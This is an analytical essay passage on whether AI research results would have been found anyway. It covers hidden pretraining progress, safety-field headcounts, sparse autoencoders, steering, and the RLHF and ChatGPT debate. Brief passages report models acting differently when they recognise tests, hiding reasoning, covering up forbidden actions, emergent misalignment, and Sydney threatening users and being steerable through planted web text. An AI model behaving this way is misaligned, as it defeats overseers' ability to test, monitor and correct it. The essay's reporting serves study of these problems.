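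Buck and Anders also give an example of a hidden multiple. People at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them in 2022. If those companies worked the laws out themselves, the absence of DeepMind's work would have delayed the companies best able to use the laws by almost no time. It could have delayed everyone else for a long time, because neither rival had published. But Buck and Anders don't say how the rivals knew, and some of them may have heard it from someone at DeepMind.

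Data could be worth hiding. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain. Even developers of open-weight models often keep their mix of training data secret. Patel and Han's results are a reason to think this secrecy matters a lot, though Buck and Anders doubt that it does. The study's largest runs used a tiny fraction of the compute behind a frontier model, so data's share of the gain could be quite different for frontier models.

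### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI released a set of measurements that seemed to show more hidden progress than Buck and Anders' argument would suggest. *Pretraining* is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i,$$

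where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and $n$ is the number of tokens. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero.

Pachocki (2026) published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, it fell by about 0.12 in the nine months after the change, compared with about 0.07 in the three years before it.

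Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Its products improved enormously over that time, mostly because of reasoning and other training after pretraining. Anyone judging OpenAI's pretraining by its products would have missed the long standstill and, at first, its end.

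This is good evidence that a company can hide how fast one part of its research is moving, but much weaker evidence of a secret breakthrough. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that public information already explains the sudden fall. On this account, OpenAI spent two years failing to train larger models. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary research at once and use much more compute. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described the first of these models in much the same way. Two years of unpublished improvements are still a kind of secret, but rivals may well have found many of them over the same period.

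The measurements also have weaknesses. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI's code sample is small, that the company changed how its models divide text into tokens, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Two indices that combine results from many tests show no matching acceleration, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

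A rival's record over the same period would help show whether OpenAI was alone. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* less than two weeks after OpenAI's appeared, and remarked that companies rarely share such data. Loss depends on the test text and on how a model divides it into tokens, so the heights of different companies' curves are hard to compare. The dates when the curves bend are more informative. If several companies' losses started falling faster within a few months of each other, the companies had probably made similar advances or all gained access to more compute.

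Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood. Competitors may also have learned from the figures that pretraining could still improve quickly, but not how to improve it. A company that had shifted most of its attention to reasoning would have had a new reason to reconsider pretraining.

### What does a steady gap to open-weight models imply?

Open-weight models have stayed roughly three to four months behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index. If the leading companies were accumulating secret methods that never got out, that gap should be widening. The frontier has been speeding up, so the followers must have sped up as well to stay the same number of months behind.

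A steady gap therefore suggests that secrets don't protect the leaders for long, but it can't show that the followers would have done as well alone. A company that copied everything four months late would stay four months behind, but so might a company that made every discovery itself with slightly less compute. If the leaders disappeared, only the second would carry on as before. Buck and Anders concede that distillation makes open-weight models look closer to the frontier than their algorithms are.

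The gap also compares release dates, which can be very different from the dates on which companies had the models. Suppose a leader keeps a new model to itself for $u$ months before releasing it, and a follower keeps an equally good one for $v$ months. The real gap is then

$$\text{real gap} = \text{measured gap} + u - v.$$

With a measured gap of four months, $u = 7$ and $v = 1$, the follower is really ten months behind. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, though it spent some of that time on further training and testing. Buck and Anders think competition has since shortened such delays. Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos a month after it started using the model internally, though it had not released the model when they wrote.

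Followers can look further behind when the leader shortens its release delay, even if nothing else changes. If the leader in the example cut $u$ from seven months to one, the measured gap would grow from four months to ten, at least until the followers could make use of the earlier release. If the leader instead began holding its models back for longer, the followers would appear to catch up. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss record includes an unreleased model well ahead of GPT-6.2, its latest public one, but outsiders don't know whether its rivals have something similar.

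## How replaceable is alignment and safety research?

People who recommend careers in AI safety often argue that safety work is hard to replace because so few people do it. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese counted 604 full-time-equivalent staff working on technical safety at 67 organisations, up from about 300 in his count for 2022. By comparison, Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 lists more than 3,000 authors, although some worked on safety, hardware or management. A plausible guess is that there are twenty capabilities researchers for every safety researcher worldwide.

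McAleese's count is rough because he looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what he calls an intuitive guess for each organisation. His figures include 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, and leave out staff who work on safety only some of the time. One commenter noticed that his estimates for past years keep going up when he revises them, and suggested that the true number might be 50 to 100% higher. McAleese replied that part of the rise came from a change of method.

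A single company can also quickly change the number of safety researchers. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model's pre-training from November to January* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. If all of them did technical safety research, they would increase McAleese's worldwide count by a sixth.

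### Does a smaller field mean a longer wait?

Suppose each team that wants a certain result has a 0.5% chance of finding it in any month. With two teams looking, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given month is $1 - 0.995^2$, or about 1%, and the average wait is about eight years. With 40 teams, the chance is 18% and the average wait is under six months. This calculation is the whole argument that safety work is less replaceable, and its arithmetic is correct.

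The wait for rediscovery is shorter if the field keeps growing. A result with a 2% chance of rediscovery each year has even odds of being rediscovered within 34 years, or within ten years if that chance grows by a quarter each year. McAleese's two counts imply growth of about 26% a year, and his fitted curve gives 21%. The curve probably understates growth because it counts each organisation's current staff from the year it was founded. One commenter estimated that capabilities research is growing by 30 to 40% a year, in which case the gap between the two fields is widening.

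The weak point is the assumption that a smaller field has fewer people looking for each result. If $S$ researchers spread themselves evenly over $M$ questions, and each has a chance $r$ per year of answering their own, the mean wait for a particular answer is roughly

$$\frac{M}{Sr}.$$

If one field has a twentieth as many people as another and a twentieth as many questions, the wait for a given result is the same in both. Nobody knows the number of questions, $M$, for either field, so we can't infer much about the wait from total head count alone. The wait depends on how many people want the particular result, and some of them may be capabilities researchers.

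Safety researchers are spread very unevenly across research areas. The organisations that McAleese lists under interpretability employ about 122 people, not counting Google DeepMind's team. *Reverse engineering*, a page of the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), puts the number of people trying to explain models' mechanisms in full at 100 to 200, and the review lists another 30 to 60 working on more practical interpretability. McAleese's list has only 11 people in *AI control*, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, and 8 still working in *agent foundations*, the mathematical theory of what it means to have beliefs and goals. An interpretability researcher may have more rivals than someone working on an unfashionable problem in capabilities.

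### Two teams find the same way to read a model

The best-documented multiple discovery in safety research comes from interpretability. A language model represents text as *activations*, lists of numbers that its artificial neurons produce. Researchers would like each neuron to stand for one concept, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in a small model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A leading explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept with a combination of neurons.

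A *sparse autoencoder* tries to recover those combinations. It is a second, smaller network that turns the activations $\mathbf{x}$ into a longer list of numbers $\mathbf{c}$, called features, and then tries to rebuild the activations from them as $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. Training makes the quantity

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert \mathbf{c} \rVert_1$$

as small as possible. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises using many features at once. With a suitable $\alpha$, only a few features are active on any piece of text, and people can often tell what each one stands for.

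Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) described this method in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, posted in September. Less than three weeks later, on 4 October, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*. Cunningham's team, most of them outside the big companies, used two small open models. Anthropic used a simpler model with a single layer, but trained its autoencoders on 8 billion activations and extracted up to 131,072 features from 512 neurons.

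The two teams had a common starting point, although Robert Huben, a member of Cunningham's team, wrote in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* that he believed both were pleasantly surprised to find the other doing similar work. In September 2022, Anthropic's paper *Toy Models of Superposition* had suggested this family of methods as one of three ways to deal with superposition. That December, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an interim report that tried sparse autoencoders. Sharkey then joined Cunningham's team, who describe their paper as building on the report. Bricken and colleagues call their method similar to Sharkey's and describe the work outside Anthropic as an independent response to *Toy Models*. Huben didn't know how directly the report had influenced Anthropic.

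A commenter on Huben's post concluded that "no one team is critical", which is fair for the autumn of 2023. Without Cunningham's team, the method would have appeared about three weeks later, and without Anthropic's, it would have appeared just as early but been tested on less data. The conclusion applies less clearly to *Toy Models* and Sharkey's report, which both teams had read. Removing either might have delayed both teams, so counting the 2023 papers as two independent discoveries makes the earlier work look more replaceable than it was.

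The tools had existed for a long time. Cunningham and colleagues trace the underlying mathematics to a 1997 paper by Bruno Olshausen and David Field, and *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* cites work from 2011 that trained sparse autoencoders on images. In 2016 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues used a related technique to separate the meanings of ambiguous words, and in 2021 Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied such a technique to a transformer. Researchers could have tried a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 in 2019, but they seem to have lacked a widely known reason to try, which *Toy Models* later provided. In public-key cryptography, too, it took longer for someone to pose the problem than to solve it.

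An early discovery may also have been worth less than it seemed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues write that they learned little in the first six months about whether the approach would work, because they measured how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations rather than whether they helped with a real task. Their prediction that detectors built on the features would cope better with unfamiliar data was mostly wrong. They still find the method useful for discovering things they weren't looking for. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further, arguing that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. If he is right, finding sparse autoencoders a year later might have slowed the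 field very little.

### Steering and other close calls

*Steering* changes a model's behaviour by editing its activations while it runs, without retraining it. In the simplest version, a researcher records the activations $\mathbf{h}_A$ for a word such as "love" and $\mathbf{h}_B$ for its opposite, and adds the difference to the model's activations $\mathbf{h}$ on new text:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha(\mathbf{h}_A - \mathbf{h}_B).$$

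The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. In May 2022 Nishant Subramani, Nivedita Suresh and Matthew Peters showed that adding the right vector could make GPT-2 produce almost any chosen sentence, but they needed a slower method to find each vector. Alexander Turner and colleagues posted the subtraction method on 13 May 2023. On 6 June Kenneth Li and colleagues at Harvard posted a technique that shifts activations towards truthfulness, which raised one model's score on a test of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1%. In October Andy Zou and colleagues published a broader set of such methods and cited both groups.

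Turner's team knew of Subramani's work when it wrote its post. Turner's and Li's teams published only 24 days apart, so neither had much time to build its experiments on the other's, and they found the vector in different ways. Without either team, the field would probably have had a simple steering method within a few months. Yet this idea could also have been tried earlier. Turner's team used the largest GPT-2, which anyone could download from November 2019, and researchers had been adding and subtracting word representations in the same way since 2013. Subramani's paper came two and a half years after that GPT-2 release, and the other discoveries followed within a year and a half.

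The discovery of *emergent misalignment* in 2025 was probably not a singleton, though it is a close call. Jan Betley and colleagues, who coined the term, reported in February that a model they had trained to write insecure computer code, without telling the user, also began to praise tyrants and give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. They found this by accident, which makes a singleton more plausible because nobody can race towards a result that nobody expects. But many people were retraining models by then and could have made the same discovery by accident. Twelve days earlier, Laurène Vaugrante and colleagues had reported that models trained to mislead people on chosen topics also produced more hate speech and stereotypes. They had not shown how broad the effect was, but they were close enough that someone would probably have recognised it within a year.

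Much of the apparent duplication in 2026 is follow-up work. For example, Anthropic published the *Jacobian lens*, a way to read out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. Other researchers posted an improvement called the R-lens, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, combined it with their own changes. Each step used the one before, so these were not independent discoveries.

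It is harder to judge how replaceable *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) was. In a natural language autoencoder, one copy of a language model describes activations in words, and another tries to rebuild the activations from the description. During checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Google's Patchscopes and Columbia University's SelfIE, released two months apart in early 2024, had already got models to describe their own activations in words. Other groups were therefore already pursuing the general aim, but none is known to have trained the two copies together in this way.

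A better candidate for a singleton is *logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2016. It assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The method treats these probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no trader whose strategy can be computed quickly enough can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Mathematicians had the main ingredients decades earlier, and philosophers had worried about the problem for just as long, but no one else is known to have found an equivalent result. Without the MIRI team's work, the result might have come decades later. But few people have used it, so it may be that no one else found it because hardly anyone else wanted it.

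### Who else wants the result?

These cases suggest that how replaceable a result is depends more on demand for it than on whether it counts as safety research. The table groups safety work by who else would pay for it or look for it. The head counts are sums of entries in McAleese's list, and the delays are guesses based on the cases above.

| Kind of work | Who else wants it | People in an example area, 2025 | Likely delay |
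|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques that improve products | AI companies and their customers | 122 in interpretability | months to two years |
| Evaluations that laws or customers demand | Regulators, insurers, large buyers | 100 at the three main evaluation groups | months |
| Techniques for rare or future risks | Few people until the risk appears | 11 in AI control | one to several years |
| Conceptual work | Hardly anyone | 8 in agent foundations | years to decades |

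Safety researchers have the most competition when they work on techniques that also improve products. A company that wants a chatbot to follow instructions and a safety researcher who wants it to obey people are both looking for the same kind of training method, which is why the effect of RLHF on capabilities is so disputed. Interpretability is becoming useful for products too. Amodei has pointed out that the law requires mortgage lenders to explain their decisions, so they can't use a model that nobody can interpret. OpenAI has held talks with the interpretability startup Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. If all the safety-minded interpretability researchers left, companies would still pay for some of the work, though they would probably care more about explaining loan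 decisions than about catching a deceptive model.

Evaluations are replaceable for a different reason. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, so if one evaluator closes, the developer needs another. Evaluators also already duplicate some of each other's work. For example, Epoch AI and Britain's AI Security Institute both measured how far open-weight models trail in cybersecurity, and got similar answers. The exception is a test for something that no customer or regulator has thought to ask about. Like the work on future risks, such a test is harder to replace, because nobody can demand it until somebody has invented it.

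For future risks, the delay depends on when the risk becomes visible. As long as models write out their reasoning, few people will look for ways to catch a model that hides it. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this is changing, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Models have also tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Companies now need methods for detecting hidden reasoning in their own products, so the number of people looking for them should rise sharply. Someone who started five years early may therefore have brought a method forward by five years at most. Those years could still matter if a serious failure would otherwise have come before the method.

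Conceptual work has the fewest rivals, and the number has fallen. McAleese lists 18 people in agent foundations, but ten of them were at MIRI and their technical research ended in 2024. That leaves eight, so by the rival-count formula, the expected wait for a typical result in the area has more than doubled. But it is much less certain that such a result would have been used than that a steering method would have been. A critic commenting on the Google DeepMind essay argued that researchers can hardly ever predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have. That is a good reason to fund some conceptual work, but it doesn't help identify which work will matter.

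Team leads and hiring managers at safety organisations say that many talented juniors apply, but few senior researchers are free to supervise them. An employer can usually replace a junior hire with someone nearly as good. A senior researcher who can train five others is much harder to replace, even if other people would soon have published the same results.

### Do alignment researchers stack?

Nate Soares of MIRI has made the strongest claim that particular alignment researchers are irreplaceable. He says that the best alignment researchers don't *stack*, meaning that a team with four times as many of them wouldn't finish in about a quarter of the time. In his view, each newcomer with real vision pursues a new direction, so adding John Wentworth doesn't speed up Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano, and Vanessa Kosoy's work doesn't overlap with any of theirs. Assistants and good management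 might double one such person's speed. Soares has tried several times, without success, to get leading researchers to work on the same programme. He doesn't think they are doing anything wrong, because the space of possible approaches is huge and few people have an intuition that can guide them through any part of it.

He illustrates the worry with a deliberately crude model. If every path leads to a solution but takes 30 years, the world will wait 30 years from the day the first researcher set out, however many others join. The conclusion depends heavily on all the paths being equally long. Suppose each path takes somewhere between 10 and 50 years, with every length equally likely, and any one of them is enough. The expected time until the first of $n$ researchers finishes is

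$$10 + \frac{40}{n+1} \text{ years},$$

which is 30 years for one researcher, 18 for four and 14 for nine. That is far less than perfect stacking, but far more than none. If the lengths vary even more, so that each path has a constant 1 in 30 chance of succeeding every year, four researchers on unrelated paths need about 7.5 years, and they stack perfectly. Soares accepts that more people shorten the wait a little, so the disagreement is over how much the paths differ.

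In the same model, the first of four researchers to finish is on average eight years ahead of the second, and the first of nine is four years ahead. Without that person, the solution would arrive that much later, which is a long delay by the standards of science. The delay would be longer still if a solution needed pieces from several paths, because then nobody could replace the person on any of them. However, nobody knows in advance who will finish first.

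Soares's evidence also comes from an unusual group. He counts only people who strike out on their own as visionaries and sets aside those who do incremental work, such as joining an existing programme and speeding it up. That selection guarantees that his visionaries won't stack. Much of the rest of the field does stack. For example, Cunningham's team built on Sharkey's report, which had built on Anthropic's paper, and hundreds of people worked on the results. One defender of gradual progress, replying to the critic of the Google DeepMind essay, thought that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from incremental work.

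One of Soares's readers supported him by saying that demanding new fields usually take 30 to 40 years to mature, because it takes a new generation to criticise the founders. Interpretability has moved faster. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda for 80,000 Hours, the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, and Nanda, one of its founders, already thinks its most ambitious vision is "probably dead". Soares may still be right about foundational theory, where few experiments can show that a direction has failed.

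### Two teams change direction

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced on 1 December 2025 that over the past year it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. It now picks concrete safety problems and checks its progress on tasks with measurable results. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic, whose interpretability team had also been trying to explain models in full. The team now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. If the two teams reached the same conclusion separately, the idea was easy to replace.

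They weren't isolated from each other. Lindsey and Joshua Batson of Anthropic had written *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* with Nanda, his colleague Arthur Conmy and many others in January 2025. The Google DeepMind essay uses Lindsey's work as its motivating example. Anthropic had found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of its alignment tests, apparently because the model recognised that they were tests. When Lindsey's team weakened this recognition with steering, the rate rose to about 8%. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda listed this study as one of his influences.

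It can't have started the change, though. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in late September 2025, Nanda's team had already been changing direction for most of a year, partly because of disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's team also didn't need Google DeepMind to show it that interpretability could help with a practical problem, since it had done the steering study first. Lindsey's stated reasons are mostly that models misbehave in more serious ways and put less of their reasoning into words, which both teams could see.

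The evidence fits a common cause, with some influence in both directions, better than it fits independent discovery or copying. Anthropic would probably have made the change at about the same time without Google DeepMind's announcement. The idea wasn't new to either company. Nanda and colleagues write that their ideas are not unique, and one longtime sceptic commented that he had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of safety problems for much the same reasons.

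Cammarata, by contrast, now thinks the outlook for understanding whole networks is far better than he had feared. He reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer of newer image models are easy to interpret, whereas he and others had found almost none in an older model. His essay offers a working hypothesis that most of the field has yet to test. Two of the largest teams have just moved people away from the problem he is working on, so if it turns out to be solvable, the researchers who stayed with it will be much harder to replace than they were in 2024.

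## How much did training from human feedback speed up AI?

RLHF started as safety research and was later used in ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced much of the public to language models. In January 2023, Paul Christiano, who had led much of the RLHF work at OpenAI, defended that work in the essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. Both estimated how many weeks sooner artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, would arrive because of ChatGPT. Their figures are guesses from the first months after ChatGPT's release, but they are the best-documented attempt to quantify the effect of one contribution.

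### How RLHF works and where it came from

Developers usually apply RLHF to a language model in three steps. First, people write good answers to a range of requests, and the model learns to imitate them, which is called *supervised fine-tuning*. Next, people compare several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score $r$, and training adjusts the scores until

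$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

fits the choices as well as possible. An answer that scores one point higher should win 73% of the time.

Finally, reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards answers $y$ that earn a high value of

$$r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)},$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to the answer and $\rho(y)$ is the probability that the model gave it before this training. The second term, with strength $\beta$, penalises the model for moving too far from where it started. Without it, the model might drift towards strange answers that the reward model has never seen and scores wrongly.

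In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used reward learning and reinforcement learning to train simulated robots and play Atari games. They taught a robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback. They did this work partly for safety, because it is hard to write down exactly what a machine should do, and a machine that pursues a rough approximation may do something nobody wanted. Christiano recalls that most researchers he talked to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He wanted to show that it worked, so that people would move on to harder problems, such as supervising an AI whose work they can't easily judge.

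The basic idea was already several years old when Christiano and colleagues wrote their paper. They cite ten papers from 2011 to 2016 on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings, and say they followed the same approach as two papers by Riad Akrour's group. Their own contribution was to make the approach work with deep neural networks on much harder tasks.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) first applied the method to large language models in September 2019, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They used it on a version of GPT-2, to control its style and to summarise articles. The same month, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) published a very similar approach in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*. They trained a reward model on people's ratings of 2,500 news summaries, then used it to train summarising systems by reinforcement learning. One version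 of their reward model used the same formula for preferences. This second group worked at universities in Germany and Israel, and simply wanted better summaries, because people judged that more than half of the summaries the standard automatic measures picked out as good were not good.

Without OpenAI, then, training from human feedback would have been applied to summarising at almost the same time. But Böhm and colleagues worked only on that task, used ratings that others had already collected, and did not build a general assistant.

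### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's next big step, InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers. The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, to those of GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt 71% of the time, and to those of a version trained only with supervised fine-tuning 73% of the time.

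The reinforcement learning used less than 2% as much compute as training GPT-3, so any company that already had a model like GPT-3 could have supplied the compute for it.

ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI trained it using InstructGPT's methods with added conversation data, starting from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training early that year (OpenAI, 2022).

### Would somebody else have done it?

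Christiano argued that RLHF had so far added little to the value of AI products, because imitating good answers worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could make up much of the difference. He expected RLHF to matter more as models improved, but by then other people would have an obvious reason to develop it. He also thought ChatGPT drew so much attention mainly because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become, and that someone else would have shown them anyway, probably with GPT-4 if not before. He made a "wild" guess that all his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent over that period, and so brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

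Habryka thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Earlier chatbots had embarrassed their makers by saying controversial things, and he believed RLHF had removed that obstacle to selling them. He argued that no other lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which he discounted because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He said a year and a half passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, but it was actually two and a half years, which helps his case.

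DeepMind used RLHF for a chatbot called Sparrow in September 2022, but Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Sparrow, had led OpenAI's first RLHF project on language models before moving to DeepMind. Christiano's own example of a likely replacement was John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT. Christiano thought Schulman would have done the same work or something equally good. This didn't convince Habryka, who replied that Schulman also worked at OpenAI and cared about safety, and wanted to see a team with no connection to Christiano.

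Habryka also remembered safety researchers defending RLHF by saying it might not happen without them. If that was true, they could hardly say that its commercial effects would have happened anyway. Christiano replied that he had always expected someone to develop RLHF, and that doing it early was useful because researchers could start on the next problem sooner.

That answer is consistent, because having a method two years early can help safety researchers a lot while doing little to increase investment, as long as companies have no use for it in those two years. But the answer holds only if someone else would have had the method ready by 2022, when companies did have a use for it, and the record before ChatGPT includes no unconnected team that was close.

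### From dollars to weeks

Habryka's first estimate was that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, mostly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano found this unreasonable until Habryka explained that he was counting all AI investment in 2023, which he put at $200 to 500 billion. The increase was therefore

$$\frac{10}{500} = 2\% \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{10}{200} = 5\%,$$

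which Christiano said he was probably happy to accept.

One commenter thought the total was badly inflated. If four big companies each invested $50 billion, they would have to hire around 55,000 people, and the commenter guessed that the major companies would spend closer to $50 billion in total. A smaller total doesn't necessarily mean a smaller effect, because if ChatGPT did bring in $10 billion, that would be 20% of $50 billion.

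Christiano guessed that 2 to 5% more investment would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. If progress were proportional to spending, a one-year increase of that size would save one to two and a half weeks. His one-year figure is lower, which makes sense if extra money brings diminishing returns or if skilled people are scarcer than money. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

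Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, compared with Christiano's one to four. Most of the difference comes from Habryka's assumption that the extra money would go to companies aiming directly at AGI, and so would speed up AGI three to five times as much as average AI investment. Multiplying Christiano's estimate by three to five gives 3 to 20 weeks, which covers Habryka's whole range. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

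Christiano expected part of any early speed-up to disappear later. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2023, he guessed that if AI development slowed by a year now, people would later make up half to two thirds of that year by catching up on the easy improvements they had missed. By the same reasoning, some of the progress from a product that attracts investment early would have come later anyway.

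These estimates are for the release of ChatGPT, and RLHF's effect is smaller. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would be at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought a ChatGPT trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect, so his figure for RLHF must be well below one to four weeks.

### Do the effects have to add up to 100%?

Before they agreed on the total, Christiano had objected to Habryka's way of assigning credit. AI investment also depended on OpenAI's existence, decisions at Google, Microsoft's willingness to invest, the transformer and much else. If each of these got credit on the same scale, he said, the credit would add up to many times the actual variation in investment.

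A commenter pointed out that counterfactual effects can legitimately add up to more than 100%. If two founders start a company that neither could have started alone, the company wouldn't exist without either one, so their effects sum to 200%. The opposite is true of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus independently, so their separate effects on it sum to almost nothing.

Christiano then corrected his own objection on a different ground. When independent causes add together, their *variances* add up, where the variance is the square of the standard deviation, the typical size of a fluctuation:

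$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots + \sigma_n^2.$$

Suppose investment typically varies by $100 billion. A hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because the variances of independent effects add and $100 \times 10^2 = 100^2$. The sizes of those effects can therefore sum to $1,000 billion, ten times the typical variation.

The correction makes Habryka's figure easier to believe. He had estimated that products such as ChatGPT account for $50 to 125 billion of the yearly variation, so he thought he had to defend a share of 8 to 20% for ChatGPT. If those amounts are standard deviations, ChatGPT's share of the variance is only

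$$\left(\frac{10}{125}\right)^2 \approx 0.6\% \quad\text{to}\quad \left(\frac{10}{50}\right)^2 = 4\%.$$

The $10 billion figure is possible, but it may be wrong. The causes also aren't independent, since ChatGPT wouldn't have existed without the transformer.

### How good were the substitutes?

Two OpenAI models allow a rough comparison of training methods. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the model-written answers that people had rated highest, and text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning with a reward model. Christiano thought the difference was real but modest. One commenter who had used the models most days for a year saw the big improvement earlier, between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002. Another had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and thought ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out. OpenAI may have improved text-davinci-003 in other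 ways too, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole difference between the two models.

The substitute method used to train text-davinci-002 also depended on people rating a model's answers, and some commenters counted it as a form of reinforcement learning. A fairly good replacement for RLHF already existed if the term means the particular algorithm with a reward model. But if RLHF means any training on people's judgements of a model's outputs, then text-davinci-002 was itself trained with RLHF and isn't evidence of how well companies could have managed without it.

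In February 2023, while the argument was still going on, Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine. The chatbot, known by its internal name, Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took this as evidence that the next best method produced an "economically unviable" product, and he offered to bet that more supervised training alone would still leave much worse failures than ChatGPT's.

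Others blamed poor training data. One commenter noted that Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's chatbot LaMDA did not, even though neither had been trained with RLHF. Branwen added that average scores on ordinary tests reveal little about how a chatbot responds when people try to make it misbehave. Sydney also read search results, so users could influence it by planting text on the web.

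Later information weakens Habryka's reading. Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that Bing had been running on GPT-4. Schulman said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024 that OpenAI's first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 had used its full reinforcement learning system for following instructions, and that they too sometimes gave "pretty unhinged outputs". The models behaved more sensibly after OpenAI mixed in conversation data, partly because labellers had a clearer idea of what a helpful chatbot should be like. Sydney might therefore have misbehaved even with RLHF. Its behaviour is still some evidence that a careless substitute for RLHF wasn't good enough, but it is poor evidence about whether a careful substitute would have been.

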